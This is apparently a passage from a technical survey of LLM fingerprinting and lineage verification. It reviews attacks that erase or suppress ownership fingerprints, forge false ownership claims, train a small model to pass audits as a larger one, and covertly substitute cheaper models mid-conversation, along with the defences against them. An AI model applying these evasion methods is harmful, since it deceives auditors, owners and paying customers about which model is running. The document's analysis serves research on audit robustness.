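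| AmberChat-7B | 4.3 → 9.1 | 7.6 → 5.0 | 9.1 → 4.9 |

Removing Instructional Fingerprinting raised perplexity by 52% to 114%, although scores on a set of language-understanding tasks fell only slightly. Removing the other two fingerprints lowered perplexity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models had overfitted when the owner planted the fingerprint, and that the attack undid some of the harm.

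An evader can also train fingerprint-removing weights once and reuse them. Zhang and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on a clean base model, then attached them to fingerprinted copies. This removed the fingerprints completely in most cases, but 37.5% of UTF's fingerprint answers remained, which was enough to identify the model.

A second team confirmed the main result in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). They ran MEraser on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B against three schemes and removed 90% to 100% of the answers each time. They also note that the attack needed different settings for each scheme, and that an evader who doesn't know the secret queries can't check which settings worked. Retraining more heavily to be safe would probably reduce the model's quality further.

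The same experiments suggest that the older schemes are less fragile than the EverTracer tests implied. Zhang and colleagues found that every Instructional Fingerprinting answer on Llama-2-7B survived training on 6,000 ShareGPT conversations. Fu and colleagues planted Chain&Hash's fingerprint in Mistral-7B by training all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, and found that training on a dataset similar to Alpaca removed none of its answers. In the EverTracer tests, no answers survived in either case. A fingerprint that disappears under ordinary fine-tuning may therefore have been weak from the start, which makes MEraser's success against the stronger versions more significant.

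### Four weaknesses in ten schemes

An evader who runs the model on their own server can leave the weights alone and change what the verifier sees. Nasery and colleagues tested such attacks on ten schemes, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights. They assume the attacker has no other model as good as the stolen one, and so can't simply have a second model rewrite every answer. They measure an attack's success by the share of secret queries that no longer identify the model. They measure the model's usefulness by its average accuracy on four benchmarks (instruction following, school mathematics, advanced science and factual recall), relative to the same model without the attack.

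The first weakness is exact matching. Six of the schemes teach the model fixed answers, so the server can withhold the model's most probable reply and return another. This often does little harm to an ordinary answer, which can begin in many acceptable ways. In Instructional Fingerprinting, the owner's precaution against accidental triggering helped the attacker. The owner also trains the model to answer queries similar to the secret ones with "I am sorry, this is a random message". That reply was often the second most probable for the secret queries too, so blocking the first word of the secret answer was often enough to hide the fingerprint.

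Withholding the most probable reply to every question damages some answers, especially short factual ones. The attacker can avoid most of this damage by exploiting the second weakness, overconfidence. A model usually gives a memorised answer a much higher probability than an ordinary one, so the server can withhold only those replies whose probability is suspiciously high.

ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint use unnatural, optimised strings as queries, which a server can recognise by their high perplexity and refuse to answer. In the test on RoFL, the perplexities of the secret queries barely overlapped with those of real users' questions.

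The last weakness is that a fingerprint's statistical pattern can leak into unrelated text. One scheme trains the model to use a KGW watermark, rather than fixed answers, when it answers questions on one subject, such as health. But when Nasery and colleagues had the model continue from common English words, about 35% of the texts carried the watermark at a p-value below 0.01. An attacker can use such texts to infer which words the watermark favours and make those words less likely.

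Where Nasery and colleagues tried looser matching rules, the table shows those results. Perinucleus plants plausible but uncommon answers, ImF plants longer answers that fit natural-looking questions, and EditMF plants invented facts about fictional novels.

| Scheme | Weakness used | Secret queries that failed | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Exact matching, overconfidence | 100% | Under 5% |
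| Perinucleus | Exact matching, overconfidence | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain&Hash | Exact matching, overconfidence | 95% | Under 6% |
| ImF | Exact matching, overconfidence | 100% | Under 10% |
| FPEdit | Exact matching | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | Exact matching | About 70% on Llama, 95% on Qwen | Very small |
| ProFLingo, RoFL, MergePrint | Unnatural queries | 100% or nearly so | Almost none |
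| Subject-specific watermark | Leaked statistics | 65% | 8% |

The paper's summary gives 100% for Chain&Hash and FPEdit and 94% for EditMF. The lower figures matter more in a dispute because a careful verifier would use a looser rule.

Even these rates overstate how often an evader would escape. The Chain&Hash experiment used 128 secret queries, so a 95% success rate leaves about six that still work, and an unrelated model would almost never give six secret answers by chance. The watermark attack was even further from allowing an escape, because 35 of 100 answers still had p-values below 0.01 afterward, when chance would produce about one. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could combine several queries, although the attacker might then notice the queries' subject and block it. An attack would have to stop essentially every query to leave the owner with no evidence.

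### Confidence and forgetting

An owner might try to avoid the overconfidence attack by embedding the fingerprint less strongly. But Nasery and colleagues argue that fine-tuning would then erase the fingerprint sooner. They cite earlier experiments with Perinucleus, in which lower-confidence fingerprints were more likely to disappear.

A larger margin between the secret answer's score and the best rival's score makes the secret answer easier to detect but more likely to survive fine-tuning. If only two answers are possible, a margin of 6 gives the secret answer a probability of 99.8%, and a margin of 1 gives it 73%. An attacker who looks for unusual confidence would notice the first, while the second could pass for an ordinary reply. If fine-tuning then lowers both margins by 2, the first answer still wins by 4, but the second loses by 1 and is no longer the model's top choice.

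FPEdit may be an example of this dilemma. Its answers are less confident, and suppressing them reduced the model's usefulness by about 10%, roughly twice the loss for Instructional Fingerprinting. Li and colleagues found heavy fingerprint losses after fine-tuning FPEdit models, as the dilemma would predict. But Wang and colleagues got much better results, so lower confidence may not always mean faster forgetting.

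### Outvoting the fingerprint

A secret answer can identify a model partly because other models don't give it. Fu and colleagues exploit this by running three models together as an ensemble, which developers also do to improve accuracy. In the word-by-word version of the attack, the ensemble generally keeps only next tokens that at least two models rate among their most likely. In the whole-answer version, each model writes a reply, the models score one another's replies by perplexity, and the ensemble returns the reply with the most votes. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret queries or which schemes the owners used.

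The word-by-word version suppressed every secret answer in the main tests, which covered three schemes and six stolen models. The whole-answer version suppressed an average of 98% of secret answers for Instructional Fingerprinting, 100% for Chain&Hash and 78% for ImF, with a low of 50% for ImF on Llama-2-7B. ImF's answers resemble normal text, so the other models don't always reject them. Both versions also completely suppressed CTCC's fingerprint on Llama-2-7B, although CTCC's trigger is a contradiction spread over two turns of conversation.

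Fu and colleagues report that accuracy on six benchmarks generally stayed the same or improved. Much of this may be due to the other models in the ensemble, the instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which were chosen for their strong scores. Some of the stolen models were older and weaker. If the stolen model were better than any other model available to the evader, which is the case Nasery and colleagues had in mind, its weaker partners could reject good answers along with secret ones. Running three models for every reply also costs roughly three times as much as running one of similar size.

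The partner models in these tests also had fingerprints, planted with different schemes. When all three models used the same scheme with different secrets, the whole-answer version became less effective, but the word-by-word version still worked well.

When a company marks each customer's copy of a model differently, customers can collude by comparing their copies. They can look for queries that the copies answer differently, because those differences may reveal the marks. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that depends on planting a large number of fingerprints.

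A simple scheme shows why the number of fingerprints matters. Suppose the owner puts each fingerprint in a random half of the copies. If ten customers collude, the chance that all ten have a particular fingerprint is 1 in 1,024. They can't find a shared fingerprint by comparing answers, because all their copies give the same answer. With 1,000 fingerprints, the owner could expect about one to survive. With 24,576, about 24 would survive, and an innocent customer's copy would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of carrying all 24.

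### Looser matching and more fingerprints

Owners have responded to suppression by accepting less exact answers. For Instructional Fingerprinting, Nasery and colleagues found that their simplest attack stopped every match when the verifier compared tokens exactly, 80% when it compared the opening text, and 38% when it accepted a keyword anywhere in the reply. A stronger attack, which looks for words that recur across several possible replies, stopped 87.5% of the keyword matches. For ImF, the verifier accepted any reply that overlapped the secret answer by at least 90%, and the attack still succeeded every time.

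Looser rules therefore make evasion harder but don't prevent it. EditMF did better by asking each question in four different ways and requiring only one correct reply. This kept about 30% of its fingerprints working on Llama, but the attack still stopped about 95% of them on Qwen. Looser rules also produce more false matches, so the verifier has to remeasure the false positive rate whenever the rule changes.

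Planting more fingerprints lets an owner prove ownership more than once. To prove it in public, the owner may have to reveal a query and its answer, and anyone running a copy can then block that query. Nasery and colleagues therefore argue that an owner should assume a query is useless after one test. Earlier schemes could plant only a few hundred fingerprints before the model became noticeably worse. Perinucleus planted 24,576 in Llama-3.1-8B with little loss in performance, enough for 1,536 separate tests of 16 queries each.

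It does this by choosing answers that are unusual but sensible, so the model needs to change less to learn them. The owner sets aside the most probable next tokens and picks one at random from the k tokens just below them. As long as the choice stays secret, an unrelated model has at most a 1/k chance of giving the chosen answer. If the owner plants M fingerprints and makes an accusation when more than m of them match, the false positive rate is at most

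exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

With k = 3 and a requirement that more than half the answers match, this limit is 41% for 16 fingerprints, 0.08% for 128 and about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ for 1,024. An owner with a larger set can therefore lose many fingerprints to fine-tuning and still make a safe accusation. But a larger set helps little against an attack that suppresses nearly all secret answers, including those the owner has never used. A team that included the lead inventor of Perinucleus used such an attack to suppress all of that method's answers.

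Revealing some fingerprints could also help an attacker remove the rest if they are too similar. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tests this by giving the attacker half of them. Fine-tuning on the leaked half eventually removed those fingerprints completely, but the effect didn't reliably spread to the others. The paper's scheme held up better with the fingerprint divided into eight parts instead of four. This supports keeping fingerprints independent of one another, but only the scheme's inventors have run the test.

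### iSeal's external key

Xiong, Wu and colleagues, in *iSeal*, combine several of these repairs. Their scheme assumes that a trusted registration authority exists and that the owner registers the model with it. It works as follows:

1. The authority chooses a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits, which determines an encoder, a small network kept outside the model.
2. The encoder turns ordinary passages into coded queries, and the owner trains the model to recover the original passage from each one.
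3. In a dispute, a judge sends the suspect model a coded query and measures how closely its reply resembles the original passage.
4. The judge uses a different passage in the next dispute.

There are 16³² possible keys, or about 3 × 10³⁸, so nobody can realistically guess one. The evader can study the stolen weights, but they don't contain the encoder. The owner also trains the model to reply in a Reed–Solomon code, which adds redundant symbols so that a reader can repair errors. Four extra symbols, for example, are enough to correct any two wrong ones.

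Xiong and colleagues report a 100% success rate for iSeal on 12 models under more than ten attacks. In one attack, the evader learned a query and its answer from an earlier dispute and trained the model to unlearn them. Instructional Fingerprinting and an older scheme failed within the first few rounds of this training, but iSeal continued to work. It also survived deleted words, added words, synonyms and paraphrasing. Planting the fingerprint lowered the average score on a set of language-understanding tasks from 59% to 56% on Llama-2-7B and from 64% to 55% on Mistral-7B. The drop on Mistral-7B is larger than the loss of usefulness from most suppression attacks on other schemes.

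The paper's proofs cover only how hard it is to work out a linear encoder from a few examples. An attacker with enough independent examples can reconstruct a linear function exactly, though at one example per lawsuit, collecting them would be slow. MEraser works without knowledge of the secret queries, so a proof that they are hard to guess doesn't rule out that kind of erasure.

iSeal may also have weaknesses that other teams have already exploited elsewhere. Its coded queries are not natural language, so a server might be able to recognise and refuse them. Other models in an ensemble would not recover the secret passage and could outvote the model that does. Error correction can repair a damaged reply but can't restore one that the server has replaced completely. The paper's main experiments don't cover query filtering or ensembles, and no other team appears to have published an attack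 on iSeal.

### What each side has to spend

The table compares what an owner must protect under each approach and whether researchers other than its inventors are known to have attacked it.

| Approach | What the owner keeps secret | What happens when a secret becomes public | Attacks by other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | Nothing | Not applicable | None known |
| TrFP | The test texts | The owner chooses new texts | None known |
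| Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain&Hash | Queries and answers | Those queries are spent | Yes, by erasure, suppression and ensembles |
| FPEdit, EditMF | Queries and answers | Those queries are spent | Yes, by suppression |
| ImF | Queries and answers | Those queries are spent | Yes, by suppression and erasure |
| CTCC | The rule behind the trigger | New triggers work only while the rule stays secret | Yes, by ensembles |
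| Perinucleus | Thousands of queries and answers | Those queries are spent, but many remain | Suppressed by its lead inventor's team |
| Subject-specific watermark | The key and the subject | The evader can counteract the watermark | Yes, partly successful |
| iSeal | The encoder's key and the passages | A revealed passage is spent, but a revealed key exposes the encoder | None known |

Evading planted fingerprints takes far less computation than training a model. Zhang and colleagues allow their evader up to 10% of the original training cost and require it to keep at least 90% of the model's accuracy. Their attack stayed well under that budget. Even at a generous estimate of 1,000 tokens per example, it needed fewer than a million tokens, about 1/500,000 of the number Meta used just to turn Llama-2-7B into CodeLlama. Suppressing answers requires no retraining and typically reduces the model's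 usefulness by 5% to 10%, while refusing strange queries barely reduces it. An ensemble takes the most computation because it adds more with every reply.

The evader has to make these choices without seeing the secret queries, and a few answers it fails to hide may be enough for an accusation. The owner can't tell from a negative result whether the suspect is innocent or is hiding the answers. A negative result from an API is therefore weak evidence of independence if the suspect had reason to evade.

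An owner who can persuade a court to order an inspection of the weights could bypass these attacks, provided that the suspect hands over the model it actually runs. Suppression, filtering and ensembles don't alter the weight files, and MEraser's short retraining should barely change most of the better weight signals, which survive much longer fine-tuning.

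## Attack studies: making an unrelated model look related

Some attackers want a lineage test to find a relationship that doesn't exist. An accuser can prepare evidence that matches models other people trained independently. A thief can add a fingerprint to a stolen model and claim to be its author. A company that sells access to an expensive model can secretly run a cheap one that passes its customers' checks.

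A test can be very hard to evade and still be easy to forge. REEF is an extreme example because it matched every unrelated pair of models in the TrFP study. No evader could have escaped a match, and any accuser could have used one to support a false claim that two models were related.

### Evidence that fits models the accuser never made

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, reviewed 16 schemes for proving ownership and found that they all follow roughly the same procedure:

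1. The accuser prepares a set of inputs, together with the answers that identify its model.
2. The accuser publishes a dated commitment, a short code computed from the model, the inputs and the answers. The code doesn't reveal them, but it would no longer fit if the accuser changed them later.
3. In a dispute, the verifier checks that the commitment is valid and older than the suspect's.
4. The verifier runs the suspect model on the inputs and accepts the claim if the share of matching answers exceeds a threshold.

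The procedure relies on independent models not giving the listed answers. Suppose an accuser collects 100 photos of cats that most image classifiers mistake for dogs, checks that its own model makes the same mistakes, and registers the photos in January. In June a competitor releases a model trained from scratch, which misclassifies 80 of them as dogs. Because the photos were registered before the release and the shared mistakes look inherited, the verifier wrongly upholds the claim that the competitor's model was derived from the accuser's.

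Liu and colleagues create such inputs with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. An image that fools one model often fools others too. To make this more likely, the researchers train several extra models and alter each image x to mislead all of them at once. If y is the correct label, they repeat the step

x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇L)), with L = L_A(x, y) + average of L_F(x, y) over the extra models F.

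L_A is the loss of the accuser's own model, which rises as the model's prediction for the image gets worse. The constant α sets the size of each step, and "clip" keeps every pixel within 16 units of its original value, so a person can still easily recognise the picture.

The table shows the results for five schemes. In the CIFAR-10 test, which uses small photos in ten categories, the suspect differed from the accuser's model in both architecture and training images. The other suspect was Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service, and the accuser knew nothing about its design or training data. The strict threshold is the lowest match rate among known copies of a source model. The middle threshold averages the rates for copies and independent models.

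| Scheme | CIFAR-10, false match | Middle / strict threshold | Rekognition, false match | Middle / strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 94% | 29% / 48% | 68% | 42% / 59% |
| EWE | 69% | 33% / 64% | 68% | 3% / 2% |
| Blind watermark | 94% | 62% / 100% | 68% | 56% / 56% |
| DAWN | 69% | 39% / 76% | 68% | 26% / 45% |
| Lukas | 94% | 58% / 87% | 68% | 29% / 36% |

Every false claim passed the middle threshold. Liu and colleagues write that the strict threshold stopped only the claims against the blind watermark, but their figures show that it also stopped the one against DAWN on CIFAR-10. The Rekognition task had only two possible answers, so random guessing would match about half the time, which makes the 68% result less impressive. But an accurate service should rarely give the wrong answer, so the altered photos clearly caused errors.

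The attack takes little compute. Preparing a set of 100 inputs took between 9 and 19 minutes on one GPU, and training each extra model took between 11 and 68 minutes. The accuser's model can also be less accurate than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model had 75% accuracy could successfully claim a model with 86%.

These experiments cover only image classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers. It would be much harder to find a question that makes unrelated language models all produce the same odd phrase. ProFLingo is probably the most vulnerable language-model scheme because it searches for strings that make a model answer common-sense questions wrongly, and a dishonest accuser could search for strings that work on many models instead of one. The calculation that an unrelated model would almost never give six secret answers by chance holds only if the accuser didn't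 pick answers that other models give.

### Easy inputs and chosen tokens

Some tests measure how similarly two models respond, without looking for shared mistakes. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, forge matches on these tests by making the inputs easier. They change each image in the direction that lowers the model's loss:

x̄ = x − γ · sign(∇J),

where J is the loss on the model's normal task and γ is the size of the change. If two image classifiers both give the right answer a probability of 99.9%, their outputs are almost identical whether or not they are related.

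The researchers tried this on three methods, using photos of dogs and flowers. The table gives the distance from the accuser's model, so a lower number means a closer match.

| Method and images | Independent model, before | Independent model, after | Derived models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff, dogs | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| ModelDiff, flowers | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| Zest, dogs | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
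| Zest, flowers | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| SAC, dogs | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| SAC, flowers | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.081 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that the attack fools all three methods, but the figures clearly support this only for ModelDiff, where the independent model ends up closer than the average derived one. With Zest, the independent model is still 20% to 36% further away than the average derived model, so a false match would depend on the threshold. SAC could barely separate independent from derived models on the dog photos even before the attack, and the attack changed its distances very little. A more elaborate attack than this one-step version might do better.

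An accuser can also choose the inputs to some weight signals. HuRef's score depends partly on which tokens the tester selects, and *SELF* warns that an accuser could search for tokens that raise the similarity between unrelated models. SELF's own fingerprint doesn't depend on a choice of tokens, but an accuser who already has the suspect's weights could still use the unequal rescaling that RMSNorm allows to move its own model's singular values towards the suspect's, unless the verifier corrects for the rescaling.

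### Defences against a dishonest accuser

Dated registration stops an accuser from building evidence after seeing the suspect model. It can't stop the attack on Rekognition, because there the accuser prepares inputs beforehand that should fool models nobody has trained yet. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model whose owner had registered a dated commitment. Without dated registration, an accuser can query the suspect model and look for inputs that only it gets wrong.

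A verifier can test the accuser's inputs on models it knows are independent and reject the claim if those models also match. Liu and colleagues suggest that the verifier train these models itself, but for language models it could use public ones. An accuser could respond by filing many claims to learn how the verifier's models behave, then choosing inputs that those models answer correctly. The researchers therefore recommend limiting the number of claims or charging for them. Testing independent models also won't expose inputs designed to work only on the suspect model, so the verifier still needs dated registration.

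The verifier could instead choose the queries. For a planted fingerprint, it would have to choose them before each model's release, even though few models end up in a dispute. It can wait for an accusation if the evidence is a trait that the model already has. This defence doesn't work for DAWN, which marks a small share of the answers that customers receive, so its queries have to come from those customers. It also fails when the evidence depends on the accuser's training data, which the accuser can tamper with in advance.

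Another defence is to select the answers with a hash function, as Chain&Hash does. The function turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without computing it. Suppose the number selects one of 256 possible answers. The accuser may know how most models would answer a question, but it can't register that answer unless the hash selects it. If each question is hashed separately, the accuser needs about 256 attempts to find one that fits. Hashing the whole list together makes this much harder, because changing one question changes every answer. Making ten questions fit would then take about 256¹⁰ attempts, or roughly 10²⁴.

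DAWN also uses a hash to choose its wrong answers, but Liu and colleagues still forged them. DAWN ignores small changes to an image when computing the hash, so that a thief can't expose the mark by submitting slightly different copies. An accuser can therefore compute the wrong answer first, then alter the image until most models give that answer. Over 88% of the altered images kept the same hash-selected answer, and the accuser could discard the rest. A hash protects against this forgery only if the accuser can't alter the input after computing the answer.

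The same applies to watermark keys. An accuser who tried a million keys on an independent model's text would expect to find one with a p-value of about one in a million. A small p-value is therefore convincing only if the accuser committed to the key before seeing the text.

Shao and colleagues propose a targeted fingerprint as a defence. The owner chooses a target list of +1s and −1s, then alters the test inputs until its model's responses produce that list. The verifier compares the suspect's responses with the target instead of with the accuser's model. Easy inputs no longer help a false accuser, because two models can agree perfectly and still fail to match the target. If each of 20 signs were a coin toss, an unrelated model would match them all about one time in a million.

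Shao and colleagues report that their two versions of this method stopped every false claim, recognised every derived model and flagged no independent ones. *SELF* argues that targeted inputs can still work on unrelated models, though they are harder to find. An accuser who could choose the target freely might register a pattern that many models already produce.

Developers can make their models harder to fool by training them on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the false match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the middle threshold for the Adi scheme, so that false claim would still have succeeded. The training also reduced the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

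### A second fingerprint on a stolen model

A thief who copies a model can add a second fingerprint, with its own set of secret queries, to the copy. The copy then passes both the owner's and the thief's ownership tests. The owner's original contains only the owner's fingerprint, so a verifier who compares the two models can conclude that the thief added the second one later.

To get around this comparison, the thief could first remove the owner's fingerprint with an erasure attack such as MEraser, so that each party's model carries only that party's fingerprint. The thief could also search the stolen model for queries it already answers unusually, instead of planting a fingerprint. Those queries would work on the owner's original too, and comparing the weights can't show who copied whom.

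Liu and colleagues argue that dated commitments settle such disputes, because the thief can't prepare evidence before getting the model. This works only if the owner registers the model before anyone else gets the weights. If an employee leaks an unregistered model, the thief may register it first. Both parties must also trust the service that records the dates.

An owner can also keep a record of training, called proof-of-learning. The owner saves intermediate versions of the model and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats the training to check that the versions and data fit together. Liu and colleagues point out that this helps only when the suspect model is identical to the owner's, so a thief can defeat it with minor changes. Other researchers have forged records that pass the check, using less computation than the original training.

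### A grandparent presented as the parent

To expose an accuser who passes off a model's grandparent as its parent, the verifier has to tell the two apart. The method that Shang and colleagues propose builds a third model from the weights of the claimed parent (θ_P), the child (θ_C) and the parent before its own training (θ₀):

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C.

The third model represents what changed between parent and child. The method gives all three models the same test inputs and summarises each model's responses as a vector. A small network, trained on known families, estimates the parent's vector from the other two. The score is the cosine similarity between this estimate and the parent's actual vector.

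In families of ResNet-18 image classifiers, the most common scores were 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents. Unrelated models scored about 0 to 0.2. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore accept most true parents and reject most grandparents. The AUC for telling direct parents from other models was 0.999 for ResNet-18, 0.952 for another family of image classifiers, 0.990 for Stable Diffusion and 0.977 for Llama 3.

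The Llama result is weaker evidence because the researchers used sibling models in place of grandparents. They reason that siblings and grandparents are both two rounds of fine-tuning away from the child, but the fraud involves an ancestor, not a sibling.

The forger in these tests presents a copied model without altering it. The hosting platform must also prevent the forger from tampering with the starting weights, because a forger who could supply a false θ₀ might submit the child's weights. The formula with θ₀ = θ_C gives θ_Δ = θ_P, so the verifier would be reconstructing the parent's vector partly from the parent itself.

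### A small model trained to pass as a large one

*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* presents GhostPrint, an attack that trains a supplier's small model to pass as a large one. It targets three audits:

- LLMmap asks questions designed to reveal a model's identity and classifies the answers.
- LLM-idiosyncrasies uses a classifier trained to recognise a model's style in ordinary chat answers.
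- Model Equality Testing, or MET, checks whether the service's answers could come from the same distribution as the genuine model's.

The paper starts with a mathematical argument about a single weight matrix. Let R be the difference between a matrix in the large model and its counterpart in the small one. The supplier corrects the small matrix with a LoRA adapter of rank r, which can change its output in only r independent directions. If R's rank is higher than r, some error always remains, so the small model can't imitate the large one on every input.

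But an audit covers only some inputs. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … measure how much the audit's questions vary in each direction. With the best adapter, the average squared error is at most

‖R‖²(λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …),

where ‖R‖ is the largest singular value of R. If 16 directions account for 95% of the variation in the questions, an adapter of rank 16 lowers this limit by 95%. The auditor's classifier may also miss some errors. If it reads the output through a matrix C, the largest error it can see is the (r + 1)th singular value of CᵀR. That is zero if C has rank r or less.

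This explains why repetitive questions and simple classifiers make an audit easier to fool. It doesn't predict how often the attack will succeed, because a language model has hundreds of matrices with nonlinear steps between them.

GhostPrint assumes the supplier knows how the audit works and what kind of questions the auditor asks, but not the exact questions. The supplier first trains the small model on the large model's answers to similar questions, and can also train it to match the large model's next-word probabilities. Next, the supplier builds its own copy of the auditor's classifier. The small model writes several answers to each question, the copied classifier picks the one most like the large model's, and the supplier trains the small model on the chosen answers.

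The table shows how often each model passed as the large one. The "best adapter" column shows the best of six versions, chosen separately for each audit. The "combined" column shows one system that switches between adapters, which is more realistic for a supplier that faces all three audits.

| Small model and target | Audit | Unmodified | Best adapter | Combined | Genuine large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
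| Gemma 2B as 7B | LLMmap | 12% | 95% | 86% | 92% |
| | LLM-idiosyncrasies | 7% | 59% | 55% | 99% |
| | MET | 7% | 23% | 17% | 100% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as 7B | LLMmap | 4% | 76% | 81% | 81% |
| | LLM-idiosyncrasies | 7% | 71% | 58% | 99% |
| | MET | 33% | 40% | 27% | 97% |
| Phi-3 3.8B as 14B | LLMmap | 6% | 80% | 77% | 91% |
| | LLM-idiosyncrasies | 29% | 64% | 51% | 77% |
| | MET | 43% | 60% | 53% | 97% |

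LLMmap is almost useless against this attack. The other two audits are harder to fool, even though MET used only ten answers to a single question in these tests. With so few answers, two of the unmodified small models passed at least a third of the time. The strongest imitation, of Phi-3, passed more than half the time until the auditor collected over 300 answers. With 1,000 answers, MET rejected all of the adapted models.

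Imitating a model from a different family was harder on LLMmap, where the attack succeeded 0% of the time when Gemma 2B imitated Qwen2-7B and 6% when Qwen2-1.5B imitated Gemma 7B. On LLM-idiosyncrasies, it succeeded more than 95% of the time in both cases. That classifier only distinguishes between two models, and it may rely on obvious differences in style that training easily removes.

The supplier needs little compute for the attack. A rank-16 adapter for a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix has about 1.6% as many weights as the matrix, and the supplier passes through the training data only twice. Sometimes no training is necessary. With five of the large model's answers in the prompt, Phi-3 passed LLM-idiosyncrasies 71% of the time, more often than GhostPrint did. Customers need 1,000 answers for a thorough MET audit, while the other two audits use one query each time.

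GhostPrint copies the large model's style but not its ability. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the adapted Gemma model got 9% right, about the same as before the attack, while the genuine 7B model got 50%. A customer could detect that difference with a few dozen problems. The gap was much smaller for Phi-3, where the scores were 78% and 86%. A supplier could also evade this check by sending anything that looks like a test to the genuine model.

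### A substitute that takes over a conversation

A supplier can also imitate a model convincingly without training anything. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studies resellers that let the genuine model answer the first four turns of a conversation and then switch to a cheaper one. Later turns cost more because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with each message. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input text, and switching after turn four cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

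The cheaper model is given the genuine model's earlier replies and imitates their style. Tian trained a classifier to recognise models by their writing and set it to wrongly flag about 5% of genuine replies. The table shows how often the classifier detected the substitute.

| Genuine model | Substitute | In its own conversation | After taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% |
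| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% |

The effect was much stronger for Sonnet than for Sol. Retraining the classifier on conversations with a switch raised detection of DeepSeek posing as Sonnet from 72% to 83%. The retraining didn't help detect MiniMax, which wasn't in the training data, so an auditor would need to guess in advance which model would be substituted.

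To find the cause, Tian changed the earlier replies and kept the latest question the same. When the substitute took over a conversation, the classifier's log-odds for the genuine model rose by an average of 6.5. When another model paraphrased the earlier replies, the increase was smaller by 2.7 or 4.3, depending on the paraphraser. When Tian rewrote them in a third model's style, the substitute's reply became more like that model's. The substitute was therefore imitating the style of the earlier replies, and it copied very little of their wording.

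An accuser could exploit this effect by having the suspect model continue a conversation that the accuser's model began, then publishing only the suspect's replies to falsely claim a resemblance. A verifier therefore needs the full transcript, including any system prompt. In Tian's tests, a suitable system prompt made every substitute model identify itself as the genuine one. DeepSeek identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

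Asking a model to flip a coin or pick a random number avoids the problem of imitation. These questions detected every substitute, before and after the switch. But long conversations also change how genuine models answer them. When asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B chose 3 in 94% of new conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. An auditor who compared long conversations with new ones would flag the genuine Sonnet as a substitute 28% of the time and the genuine Gemma every time. MET also flagged genuine models as substitutes in at least 55% of trials for each of the nine models tested.

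Questions like these are also easy to recognise. A simple filter spotted 98% of several common kinds of audit question and flagged only 1% of ordinary requests, so a reseller could send the audit questions to the genuine model. Factual questions near the limit of a model's knowledge worked better. With suitable calibration, a test using them flagged 97% of substitutes and wrongly flagged 3% of genuine models, and the filter caught at most 40% of the questions. But an auditor must first find enough facts that the genuine model answers consistently, and Tian found only six for OLMo.

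### Comparing replies to the same conversation

Tian's remedy, Lineup, compares the reseller's reply with the genuine model's replies to exactly the same conversation. The auditor sends the conversation to the official service m times and scores every reply for how much it resembles the genuine model's writing. If no scores tie, the p-value for that turn is

u = (number of official replies with a lower score + V) / (m + 1),

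where V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the reseller is honest, its reply is just another sample from the same model and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The p-value is therefore valid however good or bad the scoring method is.

If the reseller's reply scores below all four official replies, its u falls between 0 and 0.2. One such result is weak evidence, so the auditor combines several turns with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 log u. Four turns with u = 0.1 give a total of 18.4, above the 5% threshold of 15.5.

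Tian tested Lineup on 160 honest conversations and 240 with a substitute, using Sonnet and Sol as the genuine models. After four audited turns, Lineup flagged 5.6% of the honest conversations and 81% of those with a substitute. Each audit took 16 official replies, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol. A version that compares numerical representations of whole replies flagged 5% of the honest conversations and all of those with a substitute.

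The official replies must use the same settings and come from about the same time. When Tian collected them two to four days late, the test wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations. Lineup also catches fewer resellers when they switch models only some of the time. In tests with open models, it caught 78% to 79% of resellers that replaced half of the later replies, but only about 35% of those that replaced a quarter.

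A reseller that knows the scoring method can generate several replies and send the one that looks most genuine. In the open-model tests, choosing the best of eight lowered detection from 90% to 78% but multiplied the substitute's usual output cost by eight. Scoring replies by the probability the genuine model assigns to them still caught 95%, but this requires access to those probabilities. Tian also tested imitation prompts and rewriting, which lowered detection less, but did not test a substitute fine-tuned as in GhostPrint.

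The score also determines which models Lineup treats as different. With the writing-style classifier, Lineup rarely flagged a lower-precision copy of the genuine model, so it wouldn't protect a customer who paid for the full-precision version.

### Signatures in output probabilities

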